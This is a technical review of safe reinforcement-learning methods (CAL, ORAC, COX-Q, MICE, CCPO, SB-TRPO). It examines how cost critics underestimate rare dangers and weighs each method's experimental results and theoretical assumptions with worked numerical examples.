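Suppose the robot approaches a kind of hazard it has never touched, and the buffer contains no violations in similar states. All six critics have been trained only on zero costs there, so they might predict values with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With k = 2, the upper estimate is 0.2. If the true cost is 5, the estimate is 4.8 too low, and k would have to be 98 for it to reach 5. This example is derived from the formula, not measured.

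Wu and colleagues do report a similar case on PointButton2, where the upper estimate did not exceed the measured cost early in training. They attribute this to the sparse cost signal.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) provide more direct evidence in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small networks on eleven points along a line, with a value of 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the other ten. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights fitted the points and agreed almost perfectly everywhere else. When each network instead trained on its own random resample of the points, the networks disagreed to the right of the data, next to the point with a value of 5, but still agreed on 0 to the left, where all the nearby values were 0.

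CAL's critics correspond to the networks that differ only in their starting weights. Their separate training targets may add some variety, but resampling data in which every cost is zero still gives only zero costs.

Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline learning, relies on earlier findings that networks agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data, though how much they disagree depends on the task. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks with different starting weights converged to nearly the same predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. Neither result is conclusive for cost critics, but Osband and colleagues' example suggests that data that are almost all zeros are an especially hard case.

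Taking the highest critic prediction instead of adding a margin doesn't solve the problem, because if every critic predicts about 0.1, the highest prediction is also about 0.1. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest prediction to reduce the risk of underestimating cost when screening a trained policy's actions. For offline learning, *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the same kind of upper estimate as CAL, so it also misses underestimates that all its critics share.

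Osband and colleagues propose giving each network a different fixed, random function, called a prior, and training the network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The sums agree where there are data but differ elsewhere because the random functions differ. In a cost critic, this would raise the upper estimate for unfamiliar actions, including harmless ones. They tested the method on finding rare rewards, so how well it works for rare costs is an open question.

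Another option is to add a term to the training objective that encourages the critics to differ. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that does this, which improved uncertainty estimates for rewards. But *BCPPO* (2026) points out that disagreement can reflect unstable training as well as a lack of data, and that it doesn't prove an action is unsafe.

### ORAC and the search for cheaper routes

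A cautious policy can also fail because it never learns that a safe route is safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but the cost is 20 if a guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5, so only the long route is acceptable.

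With a 10% chance of a guard, SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten training runs, because that route's average cost of 3.8 is under the limit. WCSAC found the long route in only three runs. In the others it got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long route's cost.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), found the long route in eight of the ten runs. It extends WCSAC with a separate policy for collecting data, which shifts each action towards higher possible reward and lower possible cost. The reward estimate is the mean prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the cost estimate is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With the six cost predictions from the earlier example and a multiple of 1, ORAC would explore as if the cost were 2.16, whereas CAL would train its policy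 as if it were 2.52.

ORAC did not clearly improve on WCSAC in Safety-Gymnasium, where the limit was an average cost of 10 over the worst half of episodes. In tests on PointButton1, the average cost of those episodes was 9.6 with ORAC and 11.9 with WCSAC, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. On PointGoal1, it was 8.9 with ORAC and 8.7 with WCSAC, and returns were similar. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes instead, both algorithms exceeded it on PointButton1.

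The WCSAC in this comparison calculated CVaR differently because the original quantile version broke the cost limit. Over five runs, its worst half of episodes had an average cost of 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1. Yang and colleagues had found the quantile version safe on their own tasks, so its safety depends on the task and the implementation.

All these figures describe finished policies. ORAC has no mechanism to keep exploration costs within the limit during training, and McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee safe exploration.

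### How COX-Q limits exploration

COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning) applies the cost limit to data collection as well as to the finished policy. Li and Kooij combine ORAC-style exploration with a check on predicted cost, and keep CAL's augmented Lagrangian.

Like ORAC, COX-Q shifts the policy's action before the robot executes it. If the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q shifts the action toward higher reward. If the predicted cost is over the limit, it looks for a direction that neither lowers the predicted reward nor raises the predicted cost.

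COX-Q then chooses how far to move. Let r be the limit minus the predicted cost, and let s be the rate at which predicted cost rises along the chosen direction. When both are positive, the step length is the smaller of the normal maximum and r/s. In the navigation tasks, the limit is 10 over 400 steps with γ = 0.975, which converts to a discounted limit of 1.0. If the predicted cost is 0.8 and rises by 0.1 per unit of movement, COX-Q shortens a step from 6 to 2. If the predicted cost is already 1.1 and would rise further, COX-Q makes no exploratory shift. If the predicted cost would fall, it takes the full step.

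COX-Q calculates its step from the predicted cost, so an underestimate can make the step too large. If the true cost in the example is 1.2 rather than the predicted 0.8, COX-Q still takes a step of 2, towards even higher cost. Li and Kooij acknowledge that the method does not effectively control the cost incurred during data collection when the critics' estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. As a partial safeguard, COX-Q also adjusts the maximum step according to the measured average cost of recently stored steps.

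### Dropping the lowest cost quantiles

COX-Q has five cost critics, each predicting quantiles of future cost, much like WCSAC's quantile critic. It pools and sorts the quantiles from all five, and can drop the lowest before using the rest as training targets. This technique, called truncated quantile critics, originally dropped the highest quantiles to avoid overestimating reward.

Suppose two critics predict the quantiles 0, 0, 1, 3 and 0, 0, 2, 6. The average of all eight values is 1.5. Dropping the two lowest raises the average to 2.0. Unlike CAL's margin, this correction enters the training targets, so it also raises the predictions for earlier states. But if all eight values are 0, dropping some changes nothing, so a critic trained on data without violations still predicts zero.

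Pooling can also make the critics too similar, because they all learn from the same combined targets. Their disagreement is then a less reliable sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Li and Kooij name this as their method's main limitation and suggest random priors as one possible remedy.

COX-Q drops the low quantiles of predicted cost only in the speed tasks. Li and Kooij found that dropping too many could hinder learning in the navigation tasks, where rewards and costs are sparse. In those tasks, COX-Q keeps all the quantiles and, like WCSAC, bases the policy and the multiplier on the worst half of predicted outcomes.

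### Speed and navigation results

The speed tasks used four simulated robots and ten random seeds. Each step above the speed threshold had a cost of 1. In tests, COX-Q's cost quickly fell almost to zero while its return stayed high. During training, its cost stayed near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later phases, whereas the baselines had higher training costs on one or more tasks. The size of the safety margin is unclear because the limit is 5 per episode in the main text but 25 in the appendix. The humanoid results are of little use for comparing safety, since none of the baselines learned to walk fast enough to reach the threshold.

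Li and Kooij separated the effects of the critics and the exploration method by testing the critics first without directed exploration and then with ORAC's exploration method. The critics accounted for most of the gain in return. ORAC's and COX-Q's exploration both increased training cost on the speed tasks, but COX-Q kept the increase within the limit.

On five navigation tasks, COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods, with the clearest advantage on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit of 10. On-policy methods also met the limit but earned much less reward.

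Here too, Li and Kooij compared the critics' predictions with the costs of test episodes. COX-Q's average error approached zero as training continued, while the other methods' predictions were too high or unstable. Early in training, however, COX-Q also underestimated the cost, and both its training and test costs exceeded the limit.

The exploration method made little difference in navigation. Increasing reward conflicted with reducing cost in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, so COX-Q mostly behaved like ORAC. Li and Kooij conclude that when costs are sparse, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than exploration.

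The comparison with CAL needs some care because Li and Kooij ran CAL with one update per step instead of its usual 20. They did so because more updates quickly made it too cautious when costs were either 0 or 1. They explain that CAL's original experiments used denser costs, such as the robot's actual speed. The speed tasks did, but Wu and colleagues also used 20 updates on Safety Gym tasks with sparse costs and reported good results.

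### Driving, with training and test events apart

The last experiment simulated a car that had to overtake on a two-lane highway, cross an intersection without traffic lights, or turn at a T-junction. Each method was trained once per scenario, for 512,000 steps, and then tested for 2,000 episodes. The table counts collisions and departures from the road, and the test figures also include serious traffic violations, such as driving in the wrong direction. CPPOPID is an on-policy method, and the ORAC version uses COX-Q's critics.

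| Scenario | Phase | CPPOPID | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Training | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| | Test | 430 | 196 | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| Intersection | Training | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Test | 214 | 53 | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| T-junction | Training | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| | Test | 289 | 81 | 36 | 33 | 21 |

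COX-Q had the fewest unsafe events in two of the three tests and nearly as few as ORAC in the third. ORAC's overtaking result is less impressive than it looks, because its car ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q's never did.

During training, COX-Q had about half as many unsafe events as ORAC when overtaking and at the T-junction, and less than a third as many at the intersection. CAL had the fewest in all three scenarios. At the intersection, COX-Q had 1,123 events, 52% more than CAL's 739, although its final policy was safer.

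Each method was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even if each policy were typical of its method, 14 and 24 events in 2,000 episodes would be too close to show reliably which was safer.

None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01 per episode. An unsafe event costs 10, so the limit allows one event per 1,000 episodes, or two in the whole test. COX-Q had 7 times as many events as the limit allows at the intersection, about 10 times as many at the T-junction and about 50 times as many when overtaking. Li and Kooij chose such a low limit so that the car would treat almost every situation as unsafe and keep trying to reduce its cost.

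## MICE and a memory of unsafe states

On-policy methods discard their data after every update, so experience from much earlier policies can't distort their cost critics. But these critics can still predict costs that are too low. Gao and colleagues examined the critics of two such methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, in their study of underestimated costs (a separate paper from the one on EVO). They ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted cost, and subtracted this average from the critic's prediction. The difference was consistently negative during training, with both methods and in several environments.

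PID Lagrangian is a Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that an ordinary multiplier follows the running total of past excess cost. If the cost exceeds the limit by 10, then 4, then 0, the multiplier peaks just when no excess is left, so the cost oscillates around the limit. They damped the oscillation by adding two terms to the multiplier, one for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is rising.

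The measurement shows only that underestimation and violations occur together, although Gao and colleagues call underestimation a key factor in them. Oscillation can also push costs over the limit without any underestimate, and both CPO and PID Lagrangian compare measured costs, rather than the critic's predictions, with the limit.

### A bias without a minimum

Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to taking a minimum. They start from Q-learning, where the training target contains the lowest of several noisy predictions. Neither CPO nor PID Lagrangian needs such a target. In the code of OmniSafe (2023), the library by Ji and colleagues, the basic on-policy algorithm trains its cost critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and a target from the latest batch, without taking a minimum over actions or critics.

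For actor-critic methods, they borrow the argument of Fujimoto and colleagues that the policy update itself favours actions with underestimated costs. That argument assumes a deterministic policy that follows the critic's slope with respect to the action. CPO and PID Lagrangian normally train policies with some randomness, and the critic in Gao and colleagues' algorithm takes only the state as input, so it has no such slope. The policy instead learns from actions it has tried, using estimates built from

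c + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the predicted future cost from a state.

The policy could still favor actions that lead to states where V is too low, because those actions appear to have low costs. But the next batch then contains the real costs of those states, and the critic trains on them immediately. The bias should therefore shrink in the states the policy visits, unless the critic learns slowly.

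### Slow critics and late costs

Several other causes could produce the same measurement. They are hypotheses, because the experiments don't separate them.

The critic may underestimate cost because it lags behind the policy. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), the value a critic has to predict drifts as the policy changes. A critic whose predictions start near zero underestimates cost at first, and on speed tasks it may continue to do so while the robot learns to run faster and its cost rises. But when cost falls during training, a lagging critic overestimates it, so lag alone can't explain an underestimate that persists as the policy gets safer.

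Late costs may also take a long time to affect predictions for early states. On-policy methods usually compute their targets with generalized advantage estimation, which blends observed costs with the critic's own predictions. Gao and colleagues set one of its parameters to 0.95, which reduces the weight of an observed cost by 5% per step, on top of the discount. If a violation happens 50 steps from now, its correct discounted cost is 0.99^50, or 0.61, but the target is only 0.05 if the critic still predicts zero everywhere.

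*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes the same decay in language models, where the reward arrives only at the end of a long text, and recommends setting the parameter to 1 when training the critic. *VAPO* (2025) explains that with this decay, the critic learns almost entirely from its own biased predictions. This bias was positive because the critic started as a copy of a reward model. A cost critic that starts near zero would instead have a negative bias, which further training should gradually remove.

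An on-policy critic can also fit its training targets well and still be far from the true values. On the Walker2d robot, value networks in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) matched their targets closely but missed the true values by about 50%. The result concerns rewards rather than costs, and it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

Another possible cause is OmniSafe's optional penalty on large network weights, which pulls predictions towards zero. In a toy network whose prediction is the product of two weights, a penalty of 0.001 per squared weight makes the prediction 0.001 too low if every state uses those weights. If only 1 state in 100 uses them, the prediction is 0.1 too low. The effect is therefore strongest for rare dangers, though 0.1 is small compared with a discounted limit of 2.5. Gao and colleagues list a "normalization coefficient" of 0.001,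 which may be this penalty. They also rescale costs during training and don't explain how they put predictions and measured costs on the same scale to compare them.

### From stored states to an added cost

Their remedy, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), raises the predicted cost of states that resemble earlier violations. It stores states with a positive cost in what Gao and colleagues call a flashbulb memory, after the vivid memories people form of shocking events. To compute distances between states faster, it multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix, which shortens the list of sensor readings while roughly preserving those distances.

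For each state the robot visits, MICE finds the ten nearest stored states and converts the distance l to each into a similarity,

K = ξ / (l² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001.

The added cost is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities:

c_I = √(K₁ + K₂ + … + K₁₀).

The table shows the result when all ten stored states are equally far away.

| Distance | Similarity to each state | Added cost before rescaling |
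|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 3.02 |
| 0.03 | 0.53 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Because of the square root, the added cost falls much more slowly with distance than the similarity does. Between distances of 0.1 and 1, the similarity falls by a factor of 91 and the added cost by a factor of less than 10. MICE therefore adds some cost even far from any stored violation.

The formula comes from *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), a paper on exploration that gave an agent a bonus for reaching states unlike those it had already seen in the same episode. MICE uses similarity to stored states to raise a cost instead of lowering a bonus.

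MICE leaves out two parts of the original design. One is the running average by which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues divide each squared distance, so that what counts as close adapts to the task. In MICE's formula, similarity drops to one half at a distance of 0.032, whatever the scale of the sensor readings.

They also trained a network to compress the states while ignoring anything the agent can't influence, such as walls that randomly change colour. A random matrix keeps irrelevant details, so if the robot enters a hazard once with the goal ahead of it and once with the goal behind it, the two states may look far apart. Gao and colleagues found that their random projection saved training time without reducing reward or safety, but they compared it with no compression rather than with a trained network.

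The critic then learns from the target

c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where β is the weight of the added cost. In the earlier example of a step without cost and a next prediction of 4.0, the ordinary target is 3.96. With β = 0.2 and an added cost of 2.0, it becomes 4.36. Over further updates, predictions also rise for states on the way to the hazard.

### Adjusting the weight

To keep predictions from becoming far too high, MICE adjusts β according to the critic's bias ε, which is the predicted cost minus the true cost:

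β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − αε/c_I)).

Here α is the critic's step size and n is the number of updates so far. If the critic predicts 2.4 and the true cost is 2.8, ε is −0.4. With α = 0.1 and c_I = 2.0, the term in brackets raises β from 0.20 to 0.22, so the weighted added cost rises from 0.40 to 0.44. If the critic's prediction were 0.4 too high, β would fall to 0.18. Multiplying by γⁿ then reduces the result.

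The adjustment is sensitive to the state at which MICE measures the bias. At a state far from any stored violation, where c_I = 0.1, the same error of −0.4 raises β by 0.4. The increase adds only 0.04 to the target for that state, but if all states share one β, it adds 1.2 per step right next to a hazard.

The true cost is unknown, so MICE uses the discounted cost of episodes sampled with the current policy. Those episodes may contain no violations. The robot in the earlier example gets stuck in a hazard in 1 of every 20 episodes on average, so a batch of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no such episode. When that happens, the measured cost is zero, any positive prediction looks like an overestimate, and MICE lowers β even though the policy is over the cost limit.

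### Results on eight tasks

Gao and colleagues built one version of MICE on CPO and another on PID Lagrangian. The main comparison covered four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with a cost limit of 25, six random seeds and 10 million training steps. Its baselines were PID Lagrangian, CUP, Sauté and Simmer. A separate comparison included CPO.

MICE exceeded the limit much less than the baselines on the navigation tasks, with similar or higher returns. On the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Sauté and Simmer met the limit about as well but had lower returns. PID Lagrangian had a higher return on HalfCheetah, but only while exceeding the limit. On two harder button tasks, the researchers compared MICE only with CPO, and MICE met the limit more reliably with a similar return.

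As in the EVO paper, "zero constraint violations" on the speed-limit tasks means only that the average cost stayed within the limit. Episodes in the circle tasks end after 500 steps, so a limit of 25 allows 5% of steps to be unsafe instead of the usual 2.5%.

Gao and colleagues also describe the plotted costs as discounted. If they were, a limit of 25 would permit about 250 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. They more likely plotted undiscounted totals, as other papers with this limit do.

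In a second measurement of the critics' bias, again over 1,000 episodes, cost predictions were much higher with MICE than with the baselines, and the bias approached zero as training continued. Since MICE adjusts β to bring the measured bias to zero, this mainly shows that the adjustment works on average. Predictions could still be too high near stored violations and too low near unsafe states that the memory doesn't contain.

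On two of the tasks, Gao and colleagues also gave PID Lagrangian two cost critics and used the higher prediction. This reduced the underestimate but didn't remove it, and MICE met the limit more reliably with a higher return. The researchers attribute the remaining bias to similar errors in the two critics. Taking the higher of two differing predictions raises the estimate whatever made it too low, so the reduction doesn't confirm the minimisation argument.

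Comparing each state with more than ten stored states made the policy safer but slowed training. The time grows with the number of stored states multiplied by the number of new ones, so comparing a batch of 20,000 steps with a memory of 2,000 violations takes 40 million distance calculations.

### Fixed penalties instead of a memory

Any added cost might make a policy more cautious, so Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The constants lowered the return. The policy also broke its limit more often with 5 than with 3, so a larger overestimate is not always safer.

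One possible reason is that a large constant makes the critic's errors large relative to the real costs. With γ = 0.99, a constant of 3 at every step adds up to 300, and a constant of 5 to 500. A 1% error in the critic's predictions would then be 3 or 5, more than the entire discounted limit of 2.5. The critic could easily predict a lower cost for a dangerous state than for a safe one. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their rescaling of costs makes the actual sizes uncertain. In one place, they also describe adding the constant to the predicted value rather than to each step's cost. In that case, it would almost cancel out when the policy compares one state with the next.

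The ablation supports making the added cost depend on the state, but the constants it uses for comparison are a weak alternative. Before rescaling and weighting, MICE's own added cost can't exceed √10, or about 3.2, and it reaches that value only right next to ten stored violations. A stricter test would shuffle MICE's added costs randomly among the states, which would keep their average size but remove their connection to danger.

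### What the theorems assume

Gao and colleagues prove that MICE's critic converges to the correct cost values. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to every pair, including those in hazardous states. It does not cover the experiments, where the robots have continuous sensor readings and the critic is a neural network.

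The proof works because the factor γⁿ shrinks with every update, so the added cost eventually disappears and only the ordinary critic is left. An ordinary critic also converges under these assumptions, so the theorem doesn't show that the memory corrects an underestimate.

If MICE follows the formula literally, the added cost disappears quickly. With γ = 0.99 and no measured bias, about 1% of the original β is left after 30 updates, because each update multiplies an already reduced value. This happens even if the underestimate persists. With the values from the earlier example, a bias of −0.4 at update 300 would produce a weighted added cost of only 0.002. A run of 10 million steps has 500 updates if each uses 20,000 steps, so MICE would be almost identical to the method it extends for most of training. Either the code applies the factor differently, or the memory matters mainly early in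 training.

Another theorem lowers CPO's bound on the cost of each new policy by I, the discounted sum of the weighted added costs. In the earlier example, CPO's bound exceeded the limit by at least 134. To cancel that excess, the weighted added cost would have to average at least 1.34 per step, which is more than the cost of an actual violation. As β shrinks, I also shrinks and the bound approaches CPO's.

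The CPO version of MICE doesn't seem to apply this margin. Its update formula compares the limit with the measured cost alone and uses the added cost only to choose the direction in which the policy changes. That direction may still steer the robot away from stored violations, but the theorem describes a stricter limit than the one this formula imposes.

### An empty memory

The memory is empty until the first violation, so MICE adds no cost before then and can't prevent that violation. It also can't prevent the first violation of a new kind if the robot's sensor readings look unlike those from earlier violations. Gao and colleagues report that MICE complied with a limit of 0 on PointGoal1, but the memory can't have helped until the robot had entered a hazard.

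The MICE paper acknowledges that collecting unsafe states is too expensive in areas such as driving, and suggests filling the memory from recorded data. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) raises the same objection to methods that must sample dangerous states, because sampling them may damage a robot. It proposes a memory network that learns from very few examples to avoid danger, inspired by how people learn fears from one another.

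The memory may also become empty again. MICE stores violations from the previous round's policy so that the memory matches the robot's current behaviour. Gao and colleagues argue that the memory also keeps the critic from forgetting old dangers, but they don't specify how long a stored state remains. If MICE replaces the stored states after every round, one round without violations would empty the memory. Lipton and colleagues avoided this by never discarding a dangerous state.

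For noisy cost signals, Gao and colleagues suggest storing a state when its expected future cost exceeds a threshold, rather than after a single positive cost. This would also capture states that lead to a violation some steps later. But MICE would have to estimate the expected cost, and if it used the critic to do so, it would tend to leave out the states whose cost the critic underestimates.

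## Learning when the cost signal is almost always zero

Before the first violation, a cost critic has nothing to learn from, and neither does MICE's memory. Replaying extreme samples doesn't help if there are none, and collecting failures beforehand requires a place where failures do no harm. Without such a place, the information has to come from another source, such as a measure of how close the robot came to an accident, people who judge whole episodes, or a written safety rule.

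### What three safe stops can teach

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 20 metres away. It can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. In three runs it starts braking immediately, after 0.5 seconds and after 0.9 seconds, and it stops 10, 5 and 1 metres short of the obstacle.

A binary cost is 0 in all three runs, so a critic trained on it can't learn that braking early is safer. If the signal is instead the distance to the obstacle, it differs between runs, falling by one metre for each tenth of a second the car delays braking. A critic can extrapolate from this that the car will crash if it waits more than a second, even though the car has never hit anything.

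To use such a signal, the critic has to predict the worst moment ahead instead of a sum. Let h be the distance with a minus sign, so that it is negative before a collision and reaches zero on contact. The training target for a state is then

max{h(s), V(s′)},

which is the worse of the present value and the worst value predicted from the next state. This rule comes from reachability analysis, a method from control theory. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, use a discounted version of it, but with a binary h, because a continuous measure is often unavailable in practice.

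With a distance signal, the policy will still favour actions whose distance the critic overestimates. But the robot can correct these errors without an accident, because it measures how much room was left in every near miss.

### Grading violations by their size

Hao and colleagues tested their cone-constrained method, CCPO, on a braking task of this kind. Their safety signal starts from the distance to the obstacle, but it ignores the distance as long as there is no collision. For each constraint, they keep only the size of the violation, which is zero in every safe state. They combine these sizes into a single number H and convert it to a score between 0 and 1,

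s = 1 − exp(−ϖH),

where ϖ sets the sensitivity. A slight violation has a score near 0 and a severe one a score near 1.

The constraint aggregation function F extends this score to the future:

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) E[F(x′)],

where x′ is the next state. If every violation had a score of 1, F would be the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation 50 steps ahead gives 0.61. Ten steps in a hazard, starting now, would give 1, compared with 9.6 for an ordinary discounted cost, because once a violation has occurred, later ones count for less or not at all.

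F is zero for all three safe stops, so it can't distinguish a narrow miss from a wide one, though it can distinguish a light bump from a hard crash. In practice, Hao and colleagues smooth the violation size with the formula log(1 + e^(κg))/κ, where g is the negative of the distance, which gives near misses a small positive value. If κ is 5, the smoothed size is 0.14 at the moment of contact, 0.0013 one metre away and practically zero at five metres. The critic therefore still needs real violations, or very near misses, before it can learn much about safe states.

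CCPO calculates two directions in which to change the policy, g_task, which raises the return fastest, and g_risk, which lowers the average F from the starting states fastest. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other:

g_task⁺ = g_task − (⟨g_task, g_risk⟩ / ‖g_risk‖²) g_risk,

and likewise for g_risk. A small step along g_task⁺ raises the return and leaves the risk almost unchanged, while a small step along the corrected risk direction does the reverse. CCPO adds the two with positive weights. If g_task is (1, 0) and g_risk is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected directions are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8), and their average, (0.32, 0.64), improves both objectives equally.

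Hao and colleagues prove that every such update raises the return and lowers the risk if the step is small enough. They also prove that after a bounded number of updates, the risk comes and stays within a chosen distance of the lowest value any allowed policy can reach, which need not be zero.

Both proofs assume exact gradients that change smoothly with the policy. The second also assumes that the risk gradient never becomes small while the risk is still well above its minimum. This assumption applies to the true gradient, but the algorithm has only an estimate. If the data contain no violations and the critic therefore predicts no risk anywhere, the estimated g_risk is zero. CCPO's rule is then to follow g_task alone, which maximises reward without regard to risk.

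In the braking test, the car started from 15 combinations of distance and speed. CCPO's policy stopped in time from all 15, and its task cost, which includes braking effort and speed, was on average 1.05% above the mathematical optimum. CPO also stopped in time from all 15, but its task cost was 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods failed from at least one starting state. CCPO's critic located the boundary between states where the car can still stop and those where it can't, except in regions the car had rarely visited.

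Hao and colleagues also ran five seeds on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each entry below gives the episode violation rate (%) followed by the return, both from the last tenth of training. FRI (feasible region iteration) is an off-policy method that uses a binary violation indicator.

| Task | CCPO | FRI | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9 / 23.7 | 4.8 / 18.1 | 50.2 / 22.4 | 46.5 / 19.3 |
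| CarGoal | 0.5 / 28.6 | 6.6 / 30.7 | 46.9 / 12.7 | 48.5 / 25.8 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3 / 25.1 | 8.3 / 10.1 | 4.8 / 25.7 | 3.3 / 21.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5 / 13.9 | 83.6 / 25.9 | 26.1 / 17.7 | 17.6 / 3.3 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and came close to FRI's rate on PointGoal. Its gap with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is hard to interpret because Hao and colleagues don't state which cost limit these methods had. With the usual limit of 25, both would be allowed some violations in every episode. The comparison with FRI comes closest to testing whether a graded signal helps, but the two methods also update their policies differently. A run of CCPO with a binary indicator would have isolated the effect of the graded signal.

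### Aiming for zero with a binary cost

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, keep the ordinary cost signal and add no information about danger. They assume training takes place in a simulator, where the robot can make mistakes without harm, and aim for a finished policy with no violations.

Existing methods work poorly with a cost limit of 0. The measured cost can never be below this limit, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. After any batch with a violation, CPO is over the limit and makes an update that only reduces cost. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this can keep CPO from reaching the best policy. Suppose a robot earns its reward by entering a room, where one action may cause a violation and another is safe. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. But as long as the policy might take the risky action, entering more often adds cost, so CPO never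 raises the probability of entering. If the untrained policy enters 30% of the time, CPO can't get more than 30% of the best possible return.

SB-TRPO demands only part of the possible cost reduction at each update and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. It solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*),

where π_k is the current policy and c* is the lowest cost that any policy close enough to π_k can reach. Wagner and colleagues used β = 0.75 on all tasks. If the current cost is 10 and the lowest reachable cost is 8, the new policy's cost has to be at most 8.5.

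The practical algorithm approximates this by mixing two steps, one that raises reward fastest and one that lowers cost fastest. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. The mixture has to lower the cost by 1.5, so it is one sixth reward step and five sixths cost step. If the reward step alone lowered the cost by at least 1.5, the algorithm would use only that step.

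For a finite number of states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal update converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest return among policies with that cost. For the mixed step, they prove only that a small enough step with exact gradients lowers the cost, and that it also raises the return if the cost step doesn't work against reward.

The main version of SB-TRPO has no critic. It evaluates an action using the discounted costs that followed it in the episode, so it has no learned cost prediction that could be too low. Wagner and colleagues chose this version to save computing time, not to avoid underestimation. Adding critics made each round of updates take 31 times as long. CPO's updates took 25 times as long as SB-TRPO's, and PPO-Lagrangian's took almost 270 times as long, partly because PPO-Lagrangian makes up to 40 passes over each batch. The saving in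 total training time is smaller because every method also has to simulate the episodes.

With the same β, the version with critics earned more reward on three of four tasks but was less safe on those three. On CarGoal2, adding critics reduced the share of episodes without a violation from 66% to 40%. A cost critic that underestimates costs could explain this drop, but the critics also changed the reward estimates, and raising β to 0.8 brought the share back to 62%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that removing the critic makes a policy safer at a given level of reward.

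The main comparison covered seven tasks, five seeds and 20 million training steps, with a limit of 0 for all ten baselines. Each entry gives the average return, the average cost and the share of episodes without a violation near the end of training.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 7.5 / 0.3 / 99% | 1.0 / 1.0 / 99% | 13 / 18 / 81% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% |
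| PointPush2 | 0.4 / 8 / 79% | −1.6 / 6 / 77% | −0.7 / 9 / 78% | −0.5 / 27 / 59% |
| CarPush2 | 0.5 / 14 / 71% | −1.4 / 4 / 93% | −0.2 / 6 / 89% | −0.2 / 34 / 65% |
| PointGoal2 | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | −1.5 / 9 / 86% | 0.1 / 17 / 79% | 2.8 / 42 / 47% |
| CarGoal2 | 2.1 / 18 / 66% | −0.9 / 13 / 82% | 0.3 / 16 / 75% | 2.6 / 54 / 45% |
| Hopper | 860 / 0.0 / 100% | 880 / 0.0 / 100% | 160 / 2.1 / 60% | 890 / 2.9 / 58% |
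| Swimmer | 49 / 0.9 / 98% | −3.8 / 0.0 / 99% | 21 / 6.3 / 33% | 40 / 6.5 / 57% |

SB-TRPO came close to zero cost on the circle and speed tasks. On the goal tasks, about a third of its episodes still had violations, and those episodes had an average cost of more than 50. CPO was safer there, but its returns were negative, which means that the robot tended to move away from the goal. Wagner and colleagues recommend using SB-TRPO with additional safeguards once the robot is in operation.

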